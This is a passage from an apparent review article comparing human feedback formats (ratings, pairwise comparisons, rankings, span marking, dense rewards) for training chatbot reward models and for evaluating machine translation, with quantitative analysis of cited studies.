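A comparison took about as long as a rating, and in four tasks it took longer. Comparisons still saved time per item, because each answer covered two items.

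Whether that saving matters depends on what the buyer wants to know. Suppose the buyer only wants to know which member of each pair is larger. A comparison with 17% error provides 0.34 bits of that information, and two converted ratings with 20% error provide 0.28. For city distances, comparisons therefore provide about 117 bits an hour and ratings about 56. For piano notes, the figures are 76 and 18. Across the four tasks that have both correct answers and known response counts, an hour of comparisons provides two to four times as much of this information as an hour of ratings.

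But the sixteen ratings also give some information about the other 112 pairs of the same items, and about the size of each difference. A buyer who wants a value for every item learns more from the ratings.

### When comparisons give better estimates

For that buyer, Shah and colleagues proved a theorem about estimation error. It assumes that every item has a true quality, that a rating adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ_c, and that a comparison adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ_o to the difference between two qualities and reports only which item came out ahead. With n answers spread evenly over d items, and n large, the best achievable squared error per item in the worst case is

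$$\text{ratings: } \sigma_c^2\,\frac{d}{n} \qquad\qquad \text{comparisons: between } 0.0008\,\kappa\,\sigma_o^2\,\frac{d}{n} \ \text{ and } \ \frac{5}{\kappa^2}\,\sigma_o^2\,\frac{d}{n}$$

Here κ = Φ(2B/σ_o)(1 − Φ(2B/σ_o)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and B is the farthest any item's quality can be from the average. Since both errors scale with d/n, which format is better doesn't depend on the number of answers, as long as n is large enough for the theorem to apply.

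The theorem is almost no help in choosing between comparisons and ratings, though. If B equals σ_o, κ is about 0.022. Comparisons are then certain to do better if ratings are more than 100 times as noisy as comparisons, and ratings are certain to do better if their noise is less than 0.004 times that of comparisons. Any real task falls between these two thresholds. Lee and Courtade's *Minimax Bounds for Generalized Pairwise Comparisons* later improved the lower bounds, but the guarantee for comparisons depends on the upper bound.

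A standard large-sample approximation gives a more usable threshold. If people compared two items by silently scoring each, both scoring errors would enter the comparison, so its noise variance would be 2σ_c². One comparison between items of similar quality would then give 2/π, or about 64%, as much information as one rating, because it keeps only the sign of the difference. When both kinds of answer take equally long, comparisons give more information per hour if their actual noise variance is below 64% of what silent scoring would produce.

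If all the pairs within a task are about equally far apart, the error rates in the Mechanical Turk tasks imply that the noise variance of comparisons was 43% of the silent-scoring level for piano notes and 78% for city distances. By this rough check, comparisons pass the test in one task and fail it in the other. The check leaves out differences in strictness between workers, which add noise when researchers pool the workers' ratings.

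Shah and colleagues also measured the accuracy of pooled answers for three tasks. They repeatedly drew five workers from the comparison and rating versions of each task, estimated a value for every item, and compared the estimates with the true values. For piano notes, comparisons gave a lower squared error than ratings (0.444 against 0.508), and five workers needed about 5.5 minutes in total instead of 11. For spelling mistakes, the errors were nearly equal (0.358 for comparisons and 0.350 for ratings), but comparisons took 40% less time. The method favored comparisons somewhat, because comparisons contain no units and the researchers supplied the scale.

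The large gap in the third result, for city distances (0.168 for comparisons and 0.330 for ratings), may rest on a mistake. Kendall's tau, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, was 0.085 for the pooled ratings, which means about 46% of pairs were in the wrong order. That matches the 46% error in the 2014 preprint but is hard to reconcile with the 20% in the later versions. The pooled figures didn't change between versions.

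Comparisons also require a choice of which items to pair, which ratings don't. Two items can be placed on one scale only if a chain of comparisons connects them, and long chains accumulate error. If each item is compared only with its neighbours in a line, the total squared error grows at least with the cube of the number of items in the worst case, whereas it grows with the square if every item is compared with every other. Chatbot developers mostly compare answers to the same prompt, so no chain connects an answer about a cast-iron pan to one about a tax return. Only the reward model's ability to generalise puts the two on a common scale.

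### Ratings and comparisons of chatbot answers

Reading a chatbot answer takes longer than looking at a photograph of a face. Comparing two 400-word answers requires reading the same 800 words as rating both, so a comparison takes nearly as long as two ratings unless the annotator skims. Most of the time per item that comparisons saved on Mechanical Turk therefore disappears. An hour of comparisons again yields more information about the gap between the two answers only if the comparisons' noise variance is below 64% of the silent-scoring level.

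Nobody seems to have measured that percentage for chatbot answers. What researchers have measured is how often the two formats conflict. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected ratings from 1 to 7 and comparisons with an "equal" option for the same short answers from Alpaca-7B, an early open chatbot. They turned the ratings into comparisons and checked 500 pairs:

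| Outcome | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Same verdict in both formats | 40.6% |
| A tie in one format, a winner in the other | 45.0% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% |

Bansal and colleagues report that ratings and direct comparisons disagreed on about 60% of pairs. In most of these disagreements, the two answers tied in one format but not in the other. Ratings produced ties in 41% of pairs, partly because about 80% of ratings were above 4, so two answers often got the same score. Direct comparisons produced ties in 31%. When there was a winner in both formats, it was the same answer about two-thirds of the time.

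The conflict may also have little to do with format. In a separate check, Bansal and colleagues measured how well one person's comparisons matched the majority of three others, giving half a point when only one side said "equal", and found 62.7% agreement. Under the same rule, agreement between ratings and comparisons was 63.1%, so switching format reduced agreement no more than switching annotator did. One of their examples refers to "the annotators responsible for rankings", which suggests that different people sometimes supplied the ratings and the comparisons. If so, the 60% includes ordinary differences of opinion.

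Format probably still has some effect. In that example, annotators who compared two answers preferred the dense one and found the other dull, while those who rated them marked the dense one down for not following the instructions. The abstract describes the opposite tendency, with ratings rewarding density and comparisons rewarding accuracy, so the direction of the effect is unclear. AI judges show the same kind of conflict. In the training data for *TrustRoboReward* (Wang, Zhan and colleagues, 2026), an AI judge's scores for robot videos reversed its own pairwise verdicts 20% of the time.

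Bansal and colleagues also trained one reward model on ratings and another on comparisons, using labels from GPT-3.5-Turbo because human labels were too expensive. Alpaca generated 64 answers to each new prompt, and the reward model picked one. Human judges then compared the chosen answers with those of an older OpenAI model. Alpaca won 33.9% of the time without a reward model, 39.2% with the ratings-trained one and 45.1% with the comparison-trained one. When the judges rated answers instead of comparing them, the comparison-trained model no longer had an advantage. It gained 4.3 points over plain Alpaca, while the ratings-trained model gained 5.0.

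Since tests of reward models nearly always use comparisons, they may favour training data in that format.

### What strength of preference adds

Besides asking for a bare verdict or two separate ratings, a developer can ask how much better the winner is. This takes a few more seconds once the annotator has read both answers. Shah and colleagues analyse the limiting case, in which people give the difference as a number. If the noise is the same as in a plain comparison, the large-sample approximation implies that one such number gives as much information as about 1.6 comparisons when the two items are nearly equal. When the gap is twice the standard deviation of the noise, it gives as much as 7.6 comparisons, because plain verdicts reveal little about the size of a large gap. A label such as "slightly better" captures part of that gain.

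People's preferences between chatbot answers are not very stable. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared pairs of answers to their own past ChatGPT queries, one written with access to personal memories and one without. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

| Original choice | Same side three days later |
|---|---|
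| "Much better" | 34 of 46 (74%) |
| "Slightly better" | 17 of 29 (59%) |
| All | 51 of 75 (68%) |

These people were judging answers to their own questions, so differences of taste between annotators can't explain the changes. Some of the changes may have been moves to "about the same", which the researchers didn't count as staying on the same side.

Suppose each choice matches a person's lasting preference with a fixed probability, independently on both occasions, and ignore ties. Then 74% agreement implies that a "much better" choice matches the lasting preference 85% of the time, and 59% agreement implies 71% for "slightly better". These choices provide 0.38 and 0.13 bits respectively, so a strong preference gives about three times as much information about which answer the person really prefers. The sample is too small to rely on, since the 15-point gap in agreement between the groups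 has a standard error of about 11 points.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* used only the "much better" choices to train and test its model, which left 291 of 673 preferences. This is sensible for test data, because wrong labels make the score less reliable. But at the rates above, dropping the other choices from training lost about 30% of the information. Giving them less weight would have kept it.

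### The case for asking "how much?"

In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) argue that comparisons are the wrong kind of data because they are ordinal, meaning they express only an order. They want cardinal feedback, which expresses an amount.

Their example compares two models on three prompts. Model A corrects a dangerous medical error on one prompt, and Model B has slightly better style on the other two. B leads two to one in wins, but A is far better if the medical correction is worth 100 and each stylistic improvement is worth 0.2.

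The proof of their main theorem generalises this with two developers who agree on the better answer to every prompt but disagree about which prompts matter most, so that one prefers model A overall and the other prefers model B. Their comparison data are identical, so any training method that uses only those data must choose the same model for both developers, and that model is wrong for one of them. Therefore, no method that relies on comparisons alone can always find the best model.

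The Bradley–Terry formula can estimate the size of an improvement from how often it wins, but only if bigger improvements win more often. Whitfill and Slocum argue that almost everyone will prefer a text without an obvious spelling mistake, and almost everyone will prefer one without dangerous medical advice, so both improvements win nearly 100% of the time. Most datasets also contain only one verdict per pair, so there is no frequency to observe.

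Their alternative, borrowed from economics, was to ask labellers how much they would pay to replace the worse answer with the better one. The researchers collected more than 25,000 judgements and divided each person's amounts by that person's standard deviation, so that people who named large sums would not dominate. Labellers reported that naming an amount made each item take about 6–10% longer. If that is right, an amount has to give only about a tenth more information than a comparison alone to make up for the extra time.

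Three experiments compare ordinary DPO with a version that fits the amounts:

- In the first, labellers judged answers to three prompts and then said which of two models they preferred overall. Training on amounts favoured the preferred model in 90% of 401 cases, and ordinary DPO in 83%.
- In the second, a reward model supplied the labels. Training on amounts achieved more in 2,000 steps than DPO did in over 14,000, but these labels contained no human error.
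- In the third, with real labels and full training, the two methods picked out the preferred answer equally often on held-out pairs, 51.6% and 51.1%. Weighting each pair by its stated amount widened the gap to 56.7% against 52.8%. On stylistic differences DPO did better, 66.7% to 55.6%.

Whitfill and Slocum expected the near-tie in the third experiment, since their method is meant to improve accuracy on the important cases rather than overall. Still, both figures are barely above chance, and weighting by stated amounts favours the method trained on stated amounts. A benchmark of win rates against GPT-4 provides more independent evidence, with the score rising from 3.8% to 5.9%.

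The amounts may be inaccurate, because no money changed hands and people often overstate what they would pay in hypothetical questions. Dividing by each labeller's standard deviation also removes real differences, since a labeller who happened to see only trivial improvements ends up with the same spread as one who saw several dangerous errors.

The theorem is also limited to comparisons between answers to the same prompt, which cannot link pan answers to tax answers. A developer could instead ask annotators which of two improvements matters more, correcting the medical error or polishing the style. This is still a comparison and uses no numbers, but it supplies the information the theorem shows to be missing. Annotators in the first experiment answered a question of this kind when they made an overall choice between two models. Such questions require reading four answers instead of two.

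### Ranking several answers at once

An annotator who has read four answers to one prompt can also rank them. The ranking yields six pairs, but these give less information than six separate comparisons, because some pairs follow from others and one mistake can affect several pairs. For example, an annotator who overlooks the overnight soak in answer A may get all three pairs that involve A wrong.

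The Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to rankings, avoids the double counting. It treats a ranking as a series of choices. The annotator picks the best of four, then the best of the remaining three, then the better of the last two:

$$P(B \succ A \succ D \succ C) = \frac{e^{r_B}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}+e^{r_C}+e^{r_D}} \cdot \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_C}+e^{r_D}} \cdot \frac{e^{r_D}}{e^{r_C}+e^{r_D}}$$

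Under this model, pairs that have no answer in common are independent. Rastogi and colleagues use that fact when their proofs need independent comparisons: they keep only non-overlapping pairs, which means two of the six from a ranking of four. That is the cautious count. The Fisher information in the formula gives the full one. For K answers of about equal quality, a ranking is worth

$$2\left(K - 1 - \tfrac{1}{2} - \tfrac{1}{3} - \dots - \tfrac{1}{K}\right)$$

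independent comparisons. This comes to 3.8 for four answers and 12.3 for nine, although a ranking of nine contains 36 pairs.

Best–worst scaling falls between choosing a winner and ranking every item. The annotator sees a small set, usually four items, and marks only the best and the worst. If the items are A, B, C and D, choosing B as best and C as worst gives the order of five of the six pairs, all except A and D.

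| Question about four answers | Possible replies | Most bits possible | Pairs settled | Worth in independent comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which is best? | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Which is best, and which is worst? | 12 | 3.6 | 5 | 2.8 |
| What is the full order? | 24 | 4.6 | 6 | 3.8 |

Which of these is best to ask depends on reading time. When answers are long and reading takes nearly all the time, judging four answers together takes as long as making two separate comparisons. Picking only the best of the four then yields as much information as 1.5 comparisons in the time it takes to make two. In the same time, best–worst scaling yields 1.4 times as much as separate comparisons, and a full ranking yields 1.9 times as much. With very short items, a different format can yield the most per hour. In the word-sorting study by Martín-Urcelay and colleagues, ranking four words took 2.7 times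 as long as picking one of them, which would cancel the ranking's advantage over a single pick.

These figures hold only if people order the middle of the list as carefully as the top, which they probably don't. Best–worst scaling omits only the comparison between the two middle answers, which is likely to be the least reliable. Shah and colleagues note that choices become noisier as the number of options grows, and cite a recommendation to show people no more than seven. Seven chatbot answers of 400 words each come to 2,800 words, so the sensible limit for text is probably lower.

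## What does marking spans of text cost, and what does it add?

Marking the overnight soak in answer A takes an annotator longer than choosing B, and developers then have to work out how to use the mark.

### Turning disliked passages into training pairs

CH-Wang and colleagues started with Yelp reviews, news articles, Wikipedia pages and AI papers. GPT-4.1 generated demanding questions about each document, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, wrote two answers to each question. In a pilot study, three annotators marked passages and explained in their own words what they liked or disliked. The researchers sorted these explanations into 20 reasons for liking a passage and 19 for disliking one, such as wordiness or a factual mistake.

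Four new annotators then read pairs of answers, highlighted passages, ticked reasons for each passage, and finally chose the better answer. They marked an average of 4.7 disliked passages per answer and only 0.5 liked ones. The 1,448 marks cover about 115,000 words in total, or roughly 80 words each, so annotators were often marking something like a paragraph rather than a wrong word.

Llama then received its own answer with one annotator's marks and reasons, and fixed the disliked passages one at a time, from top to bottom. An answer with five disliked passages therefore produced six versions. The researchers paired each version with the next, treating the later one as preferred, and trained Llama on these pairs and on several alternatives. Four people then made 263 comparisons of the resulting models' answers to 40 new prompts. The researchers converted the verdicts into Elo scores, where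 a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time.

| Training data | Preference pairs | Elo score | 95% interval for the gap to the top score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original Llama) | 0 | 1383 | −305 to −71 |
| Imitation of the final rewrites | 0 | 1377 | −310 to −70 |
| Comparisons of two Llama answers | 277 | 1465 | −247 to −4 |
| Original answer and first edit | 277 | 1525 | −183 to +52 |
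| Original answer and final rewrite | 277 | 1612 | −155 to +52 |
| Sample of the stepwise edits | 277 | 1620 | −120 to +105 |
| All stepwise edits | 1,303 | 1634 | |

Human judges favoured the model trained on all stepwise edits over the one trained on comparisons by 169 points, equivalent to winning 73% of the time. The size of this advantage is very uncertain, because the interval for the win rate runs from 51% to 81%. In 2,898 comparisons by an AI judge, the gap was 253 points, with an interval from 207 to 291.

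### What fits into 36 seconds

The full protocol took 455 seconds, only 36 more than the plain comparison (419), yet the average annotator marked about ten passages and ticked about 40 boxes in it. Nobody could do that in 36 seconds, so either marking replaced time that annotators otherwise spend rereading and weighing the answers, or the two figures come from conditions that differed in some other way.

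CH-Wang and colleagues don't explain how they obtained the 419 seconds for plain comparisons. Their instructions put the comparison after the highlighting, and they don't describe a separate group that only made comparisons. If the same four people made the plain comparisons first, while they were still learning the task, the 419 seconds would be too high and the 9% overhead for highlighting too low. A proper test would randomly assign items to plain comparison or to highlighting followed by comparison.

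An older experiment came closer to that. In *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization* (2007), Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko had four people classify film reviews as positive or negative. For one set of 50 reviews, the annotators gave only the class. For another set, they also highlighted phrases that justified it. Two of the annotators, A1 and A2, were paid students, and the researchers mixed the sets for them so that practice would not favour either one. The other two, AX and AY, were among the paper's authors.

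| Annotator | Phrases marked per review | Seconds per kilobyte of text, class only | Seconds per kilobyte, class and phrases | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 5.0 | 15 | 24 | 1.6 |
| A2 | 10.1 | 7 | 30 | 4.5 |
| AX | 6.5 | 9 | 17 | 1.9 |
| AY | 11.4 | 25 | 61 | 2.4 |

In this experiment, stating reasons roughly doubled the time for three annotators and more than quadrupled it for A2. CH-Wang and colleagues still cite it as evidence that stating reasons adds little burden. Zaidan and colleagues did consider a doubling low, given how many phrases people marked, and they expected a smaller overhead on tasks where the basic judgement is harder.

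The two results are easier to reconcile when we compare the time per mark. Each highlighted phrase added between 5 and 13 seconds, depending on the annotator. At that rate, the ten marks on a pair of Llama answers would take about 55 to 130 seconds, or 13% to 31% of the 419-second comparison, even without any boxes to tick. On long texts, then, a cautious break-even rule would require span annotation to supply up to about a third more information than a comparison, rather than 9% more, which is still a modest requirement.

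Practice probably reduces the extra time it takes to explain a judgement. In *Why Is That Relevant?* (2016), a study of more than 10,000 judgements about whether web pages were relevant to a search, experienced crowdworkers needed almost no extra time to give reasons. The 21 evaluators in *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), however, took about 57 seconds to judge a chatbot's answers and then about five minutes per item to talk through their reasoning. They did this in a separate session, so they had to go over the conversation again.

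Other recent timings come from translation, where marking errors is a standard way to evaluate systems. For *Pearmut* (2026), ten bilingual speakers marked errors in 540 translations, averaging 145 seconds per item in one interface and 124 in another. The uncertainty ranges overlap, but if the gap is real, changing the software saves more than half as much time as CH-Wang and colleagues attribute to marking. In *Contrastive ESA* (2026), annotators spent less time per translation when they saw two side by side instead of one. Adding a third or fourth saved no more time, though annotators were most consistent with three. Neither comparison included a condition without marking, so the 9% figure still has no direct replication.

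### The marks or the rewriting?

The 169-point gap could have several causes besides the annotators' marks. The models trained on edits were first trained to imitate the final rewrites. The comparison-trained model skipped this stage because a comparison includes no rewrite to imitate. The stage didn't help by itself, since Llama scored 1377 with this stage alone and 1383 without it. It could still have made the later training more effective by making Llama more likely to produce text like the rewrites.

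The rewriting is harder to rule out. Both answers in a plain comparison are first attempts, but the winner in an edited pair is a second attempt, which Llama made with the source document, a list of complaints and an instruction to improve. Llama might have improved its answers without the complaints. The experiment didn't have Llama revise its work without marks or with marks from another model, and CH-Wang and colleagues leave the latter for future research.

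Edits can help even when no person marks any text. In *Aligning Large Language Models via Fine-grained Supervision*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2024) had a language model, Claude 2, improve the losing answer in each existing preference pair with as few changes as possible. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on the edited pairs beat a reference model 51.2% of the time, compared with 46.5% for the same model trained on the original pairs. Claude also judged the answers and may have favoured its own style. Even so, some of the gain in CH-Wang and colleagues' experiment could come from editing that needed no annotator.

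The number of pairs explains very little of the gain. Using all 1,303 pairs from stepwise edits instead of a sample of 277 raised the score by 14 points, equivalent to winning 52% of the time, and the difference was not statistically significant. CH-Wang and colleagues also caution against simply counting pairs.

Comparing the methods by hours is fairer, and it also favours span annotation. Each annotated item covers two answers, so it yields two pairs, each an original and its final rewrite. By the paper's counts, 277 pairs require about 139 items, or 17.5 hours at 455 seconds each. The 277 comparisons require 32 hours and produced a model that scored 147 points lower, though the interval for that gap would be wide.

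CH-Wang and colleagues also suggest that annotators might need to mark only one passage per answer, because the sample of 277 edits did so well. But that sample came from answers on which annotators had marked every passage they wanted to, and many of its pairs start from a version that Llama had already partly repaired. The "first edit" condition used only one mark per answer, the one nearest the top, and scored 1525. Marking the worst passage instead might score higher.

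### More marks or more documents

The film-review experiment involved no rewriting, so it is a cleaner test of how much the marks help. Zaidan and colleagues trained a classifier whose only input was which words a review contained. For each highlighted phrase, they made a copy of the review with that phrase deleted, and required the classifier to be less confident about the copy than about the original. Without the highlights, the classifier has to learn which of the several hundred words in a positive review made it positive.

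| Training reviews | No phrases marked | Half the reviews marked | All reviews marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 86.9% | 89.2% | 89.3% |
| 1,600 | 88.5% | 91.7% | 92.2% |

Marking half of 800 reviews gave higher accuracy than doubling the reviews to 1,600 without marks. Marking is the better use of time if a marked review takes less than three times as long as an unmarked one, because at three times as long, 400 marked and 400 unmarked reviews take the same time as 1,600 unmarked ones. Three of the four annotators were below that limit, and the fourth, A2, was well above it. Marking the other 400 reviews brought little further benefit.

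These results may not hold for reward models, which start from language models that already associate "enchanting" with praise. One of the authors also marked all the training reviews, probably more carefully than a typical annotator would.

### Dense rewards and credit assignment

Span labels can also train a reward model directly. Language models write one token (a word or part of one) at a time. In ordinary RLHF, the reward model scores the finished answer, and the algorithm attaches this score to the last token. If answer A about the pan gets a low score, the score doesn't show that the overnight soak was the problem and the other sentences were fine. Working out which part of a sequence earned the reward is called the credit assignment problem, which *Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2025) describes as particularly difficult when the only reward comes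 at the end.

The algorithm can still find the fault by trial and error, because over many sampled answers, those with a soaking step will score lower on average. But the rest of each answer varies too. Suppose an answer has 20 sentences whose quality varies independently and by equal amounts. The total then has 20 times the variance of one sentence's contribution, so the algorithm needs roughly 20 times as many samples to measure one sentence's effect as it would if each sentence had its own noisy score. In practice the disadvantage is smaller, because the usual algorithm also trains a value model, which predicts the final reward from a partial answer.

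A dense reward gives scores throughout the answer. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, built one from human marks on answers to factual questions. Annotators marked irrelevant or repetitive text, marked false or unverifiable claims, and noted missing information. The researchers turned the marks into yes-or-no labels on fixed segments, so that a sentence counted as false if any part of it overlapped a mark for falsehood. They then trained one reward model for each type of error and added up the results:

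$$r_t = \sum_{k}\sum_{j} \mathbb{1}(t = T_j^k)\, w_k R_k(x, y, j) \;-\; \beta \log\frac{P_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{P_{\text{init}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

Here R_k is the score from the reward model for error type k on segment j, w_k is that model's weight, and T_j^k is the last token of the segment. The final term penalises the language model for moving away from its starting point. Wu and colleagues set the weights at 0.3 for relevance and 0.5 for factual accuracy, and both models return +1 or −1. A short sentence that tells the user to soak the pan is relevant but wrong, so it would receive a reward of 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2, while a correct and relevant one would receive 0.8.

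Marked spans show where an answer's faults are, but not how a user would weigh a false sentence against a dull one, so someone has to choose the weights. An annotator who compares two whole answers makes this trade-off in choosing between them. When the researchers removed the relevance model, in effect giving relevance no weight, answers became 76% longer because the language model copied out large parts of the source.

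Annotators spent about six minutes per question whether they marked spans or compared answers, and Wu and colleagues conclude that detailed feedback takes no more time. But span annotation took four times as long per answer, because an annotator marked and rewrote one answer in the time it took to read four answers and judge all six pairs.

In the final test, annotators evaluated answers to 200 questions. The model trained on detailed feedback made fewer factual errors than the one trained on comparisons, and its answers were more complete in 19.5% of cases and less complete in 9.5%. Annotators preferred its answers overall in 30.5% of cases (61 questions) and the other model's in 24.5% (49 questions), with ties in the rest. Two equally good models would produce a gap at least this large about three times in ten. Training on the marked spans therefore clearly reduced the kinds of errors that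 annotators had marked, but the evidence that people liked the answers better overall is weak.

### Dense rewards without human marks

Developers can also make rewards dense without collecting any marks. In another experiment, Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2, an early language model, to avoid toxic language, using an existing toxicity detector for the reward. In one version, the model received a single score for the finished text. In the other, the detector ran after every sentence, and the model received the change in score since the previous sentence. These changes add up to the final score, apart from a constant, so both versions had the same goal and differed only in when the reward arrived. Average worst-case toxicity fell from 0.192 to 0.130 with the single score and to 0.081 with the sentence-level rewards, even though the texts were at most 48 tokens long.

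Since then, researchers have tried to get the same benefit from ordinary overall labels. *S2T-RLHF* (2026) divides an overall reward among sentences and then among tokens. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) argues that labelling dense rewards by hand cannot keep up with the amount of data in modern training, and describes a reward model that learns token-level scores from overall labels.

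Dense rewards may also save more computing than human work. Xu and colleagues used the differences between each edited answer and its original to train a reward model that scores individual tokens. If the two versions are equally long, the unchanged words cancel out in the Bradley–Terry formula, so only the edited words are rewarded or penalized. Using this reward model cut the time for reinforcement learning from four hours to two. The win rate rose only from 51.2% to 51.6%, well within the margin of error. Nearly all of the improvement in quality had come from the edited pairs.

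Human marks should still help in cases that an automatic method would get wrong. If annotators reject answer A because of the soaking step, a model that has to infer the reason from overall verdicts may attribute the rejection to the friendly tone instead.

### What low agreement means

In CH-Wang and colleagues' study, all four annotators marked the same 100 items, and their agreement on exact passages and reasons was negligible. The researchers argue that this does not mean the annotators disagreed, because nobody had asked them to mark everything and each may have left out marks they would have accepted as reasonable. Simple arithmetic supports this. If an answer has 20 real faults and two people each mark five at random, they will share only 1.25 marks on average, even if each would accept all of the other's.

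But arbitrary marks would produce the same low overlap. To tell the difference, researchers would have to ask people to review one another's marks. Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025) ran a similar review in *Real-World Summarization*, where 124 crowdworkers marked errors in short hotel descriptions written by AI. Only 24% of the workers passed the attention checks. When experts reviewed 60 of the marks, they found no error in 32. The researchers suspect that workers marked statements they couldn't quickly find in the source text. If a model had rewritten those 60 passages, as in CH-Wang and colleagues' method, it would have changed accurate text more than half the time.

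Agreement is much higher when trained people look for factual errors. For *When Models Lie, We Learn* (2025), three annotators with master's degrees marked false statements in 100 answers. For any two of them, the text both marked averaged 76.8% of the text either marked. The remaining disagreement is often about boundaries. The annotators in *MisSpans* (2026) mostly agreed on which pieces of a fake news story were false, but not on where each one began and ended. According to *Enoki* (2026), people often mark a whole phrase that contains an error instead of the few words that are wrong.

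Converting marks into sentence labels removes much of this variation. Wu and colleagues' annotators rarely chose the same boundaries, but they agreed 92% of the time on whether a sentence contained a factual error and 83% of the time on whether a smaller segment was irrelevant. Roughly half of those smaller segments in the training data contained an error, so chance agreement would be about 50%, and 83% agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.66. CH-Wang and colleagues' plain comparisons had a kappa of 0.47.

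The harm from an overlooked fault depends on the training method. CH-Wang and colleagues make no assumption about unmarked text, so the model only misses a chance to learn from that fault. Wu and colleagues label every unmarked segment as free of errors, so an overlooked fault becomes a wrong label. Their annotators therefore need to search the whole answer, which takes longer than marking whatever stands out.

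Language models can also mark spans. In *LLMs as Span Annotators*, Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) found that the models make mistakes at about the same rate as skilled crowdworkers and cost far less per mark, although their marks agree only moderately with people's. Schmidtová and colleagues found that GPT-4o marked far too many errors in hotel descriptions, often for nonsensical reasons.

### When finer labels did worse

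*Beyond Thumbs Up/Down* (Collins, Kim and colleagues, 2024) provides a counterexample from image generation. It used about 5,000 AI-generated images, each with satisfaction ratings from nine people. One reward model learned to predict the average rating directly. Others predicted up to 12 attributes, such as whether the image was distorted or matched the nouns in the prompt, then combined them in a weighted sum. The direct model predicted new ratings better and needed fewer labels. When people compared the images that each kind of model favoured, they chose the direct model's image 25.6% of the time and the attribute-based model's 24.9%, and were otherwise unsure.

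This is only weak evidence against detailed human feedback, because the attribute scores came from AI models and added no new judgements from the people whose ratings the researchers wanted to predict. The two-step design could also lose information, since anything the 12 attributes left out could not affect the predicted rating.

Collins and colleagues ran a second experiment to find out when attributes do help. They created an artificial rating that depended on only three attributes: whether the image was photorealistic, visually compelling and chaotic. Reward models that learned those three did better than a model that learned only the rating. Adding more attributes had little effect, and using only irrelevant ones made the results much worse. Span annotation partly avoids this problem because annotators choose what to mark, so developers don't have to guess every relevant attribute in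 advance.

The same researchers timed people as they compared images. Choosing the better image overall took 53 seconds. Answering separate questions about eight aspects of quality took 186 seconds in total, with individual questions taking between 13 seconds (for "funny") and 56 seconds (for "distorted"). People were unsure which image was funnier 99% of the time, so that question produced almost no information. An annotator who marks passages can leave such an aspect out.

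Overall scores are also less useful if developers want to predict each aspect separately rather than overall preference. In *When Is Coarse Supervision Worth It?*, Xu, Jha and colleagues (2026) prove for a simple linear model with K aspects that spending part of a fixed budget on overall scores always reduces the prediction error by less than 1/K, if at all, however cheap those scores are. With eight aspects, the reduction is less than 12.5%.

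## What has machine translation evaluation found about scores and error marking?

Machine translation researchers were comparing simple and detailed feedback long before chatbot developers were. Since 2006, the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) has run an annual competition in which people judge the output of rival systems. The organisers publish the judgements and have changed the protocol several times. Researchers have often had the same translations judged again under a different protocol. These researchers want to rank systems rather than train them, but like chatbot developers, they have to choose between one overall verdict and detailed marks.

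### From rankings to marked errors

In WMT's first two years, annotators rated each translation for adequacy (whether it kept the meaning) and fluency (whether it read well). WMT switched to rankings in 2008 because ranking took less effort and annotators agreed more often. But rankings, like comparisons, give no absolute measure of quality, and a system that happens to face strong rivals looks worse than it is. Direct Assessment (DA), which replaced rankings in 2017, avoids both problems. Annotators score each translation from 0 to 100, and a system's result is the average of its scores.

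Single direct assessment (DA) scores are noisy. *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (Song, Riley and colleagues, 2025) reports that DA is reliable when each item receives 15 or more judgements. As systems improved, raters using DA also began to score good human translations below machine output. WMT therefore introduced Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) for part of its evaluation in 2021. In MQM, trained professionals mark every error, choose its category from a long list (such as "fluency/grammar") and label it minor or major. They don't assign a score themselves. A formula deducts 5 points for each major error and 1 for each minor one.

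MQM needs experts, who are expensive and, for some languages, unavailable. *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (2025) reports nearly 50 language pairs with DA scores from WMT but only seven with MQM annotations. Error Span Annotation (ESA), which WMT adopted in 2024, is a compromise in which annotators mark errors as minor or major without categorizing them, then give a score from 0 to 100.

### ESA against MQM

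Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024), in *Error Span Annotation*, tested the new protocol (ESA) on 13 sets of English-to-German translations, 12 by machines and one by people. They hired three separate groups: eight bilingual speakers and ten translators for two runs of ESA, and ten experienced MQM annotators for a rerun of MQM. Their standard of comparison was the MQM annotations that WMT had already collected for the same texts.

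| | ESA | MQM rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Median time per paragraph, all annotators pooled | 29 s | 38 s |
| Median time per paragraph, averaged over annotators | 34 s | 49 s |
| Pairs of systems in the same order as in WMT's MQM | 94.9% | 94.9% |
| Same annotator two months later, rank correlation | 0.149 | 0.207 |
| Same annotator two months later, linear correlation | 0.403 | 0.189 |
| Different annotators, rank correlation | 0.254 | 0.116 |
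| Different annotators, linear correlation | 0.482 | 0.281 |
| Planted error led to a worse score | 86% | 78% |
| Planted error marked | 56% | 76% |

ESA took 9 to 15 seconds less per paragraph than MQM. It saved proportionally more money than time, because the MQM experts earned twice the hourly wage of the ESA annotators. When a paragraph took 34 seconds with ESA and 49 with MQM, MQM cost about 2.9 times as much.

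Thirteen systems form 78 pairs, so 94.9% means each protocol put 74 pairs in the same order as WMT's MQM. The two protocols may have missed different pairs, so they could agree with each other on as few as 70. Both groups of annotators ranked the systems this well with very few marks. Those in the MQM rerun made 0.53 marks per segment (here a paragraph), whereas WMT's annotators had made 3.37 under nearly the same instructions. Missed errors matter less for ranking systems, because they average out over some 150 segments per system, than for training a model on the marks.

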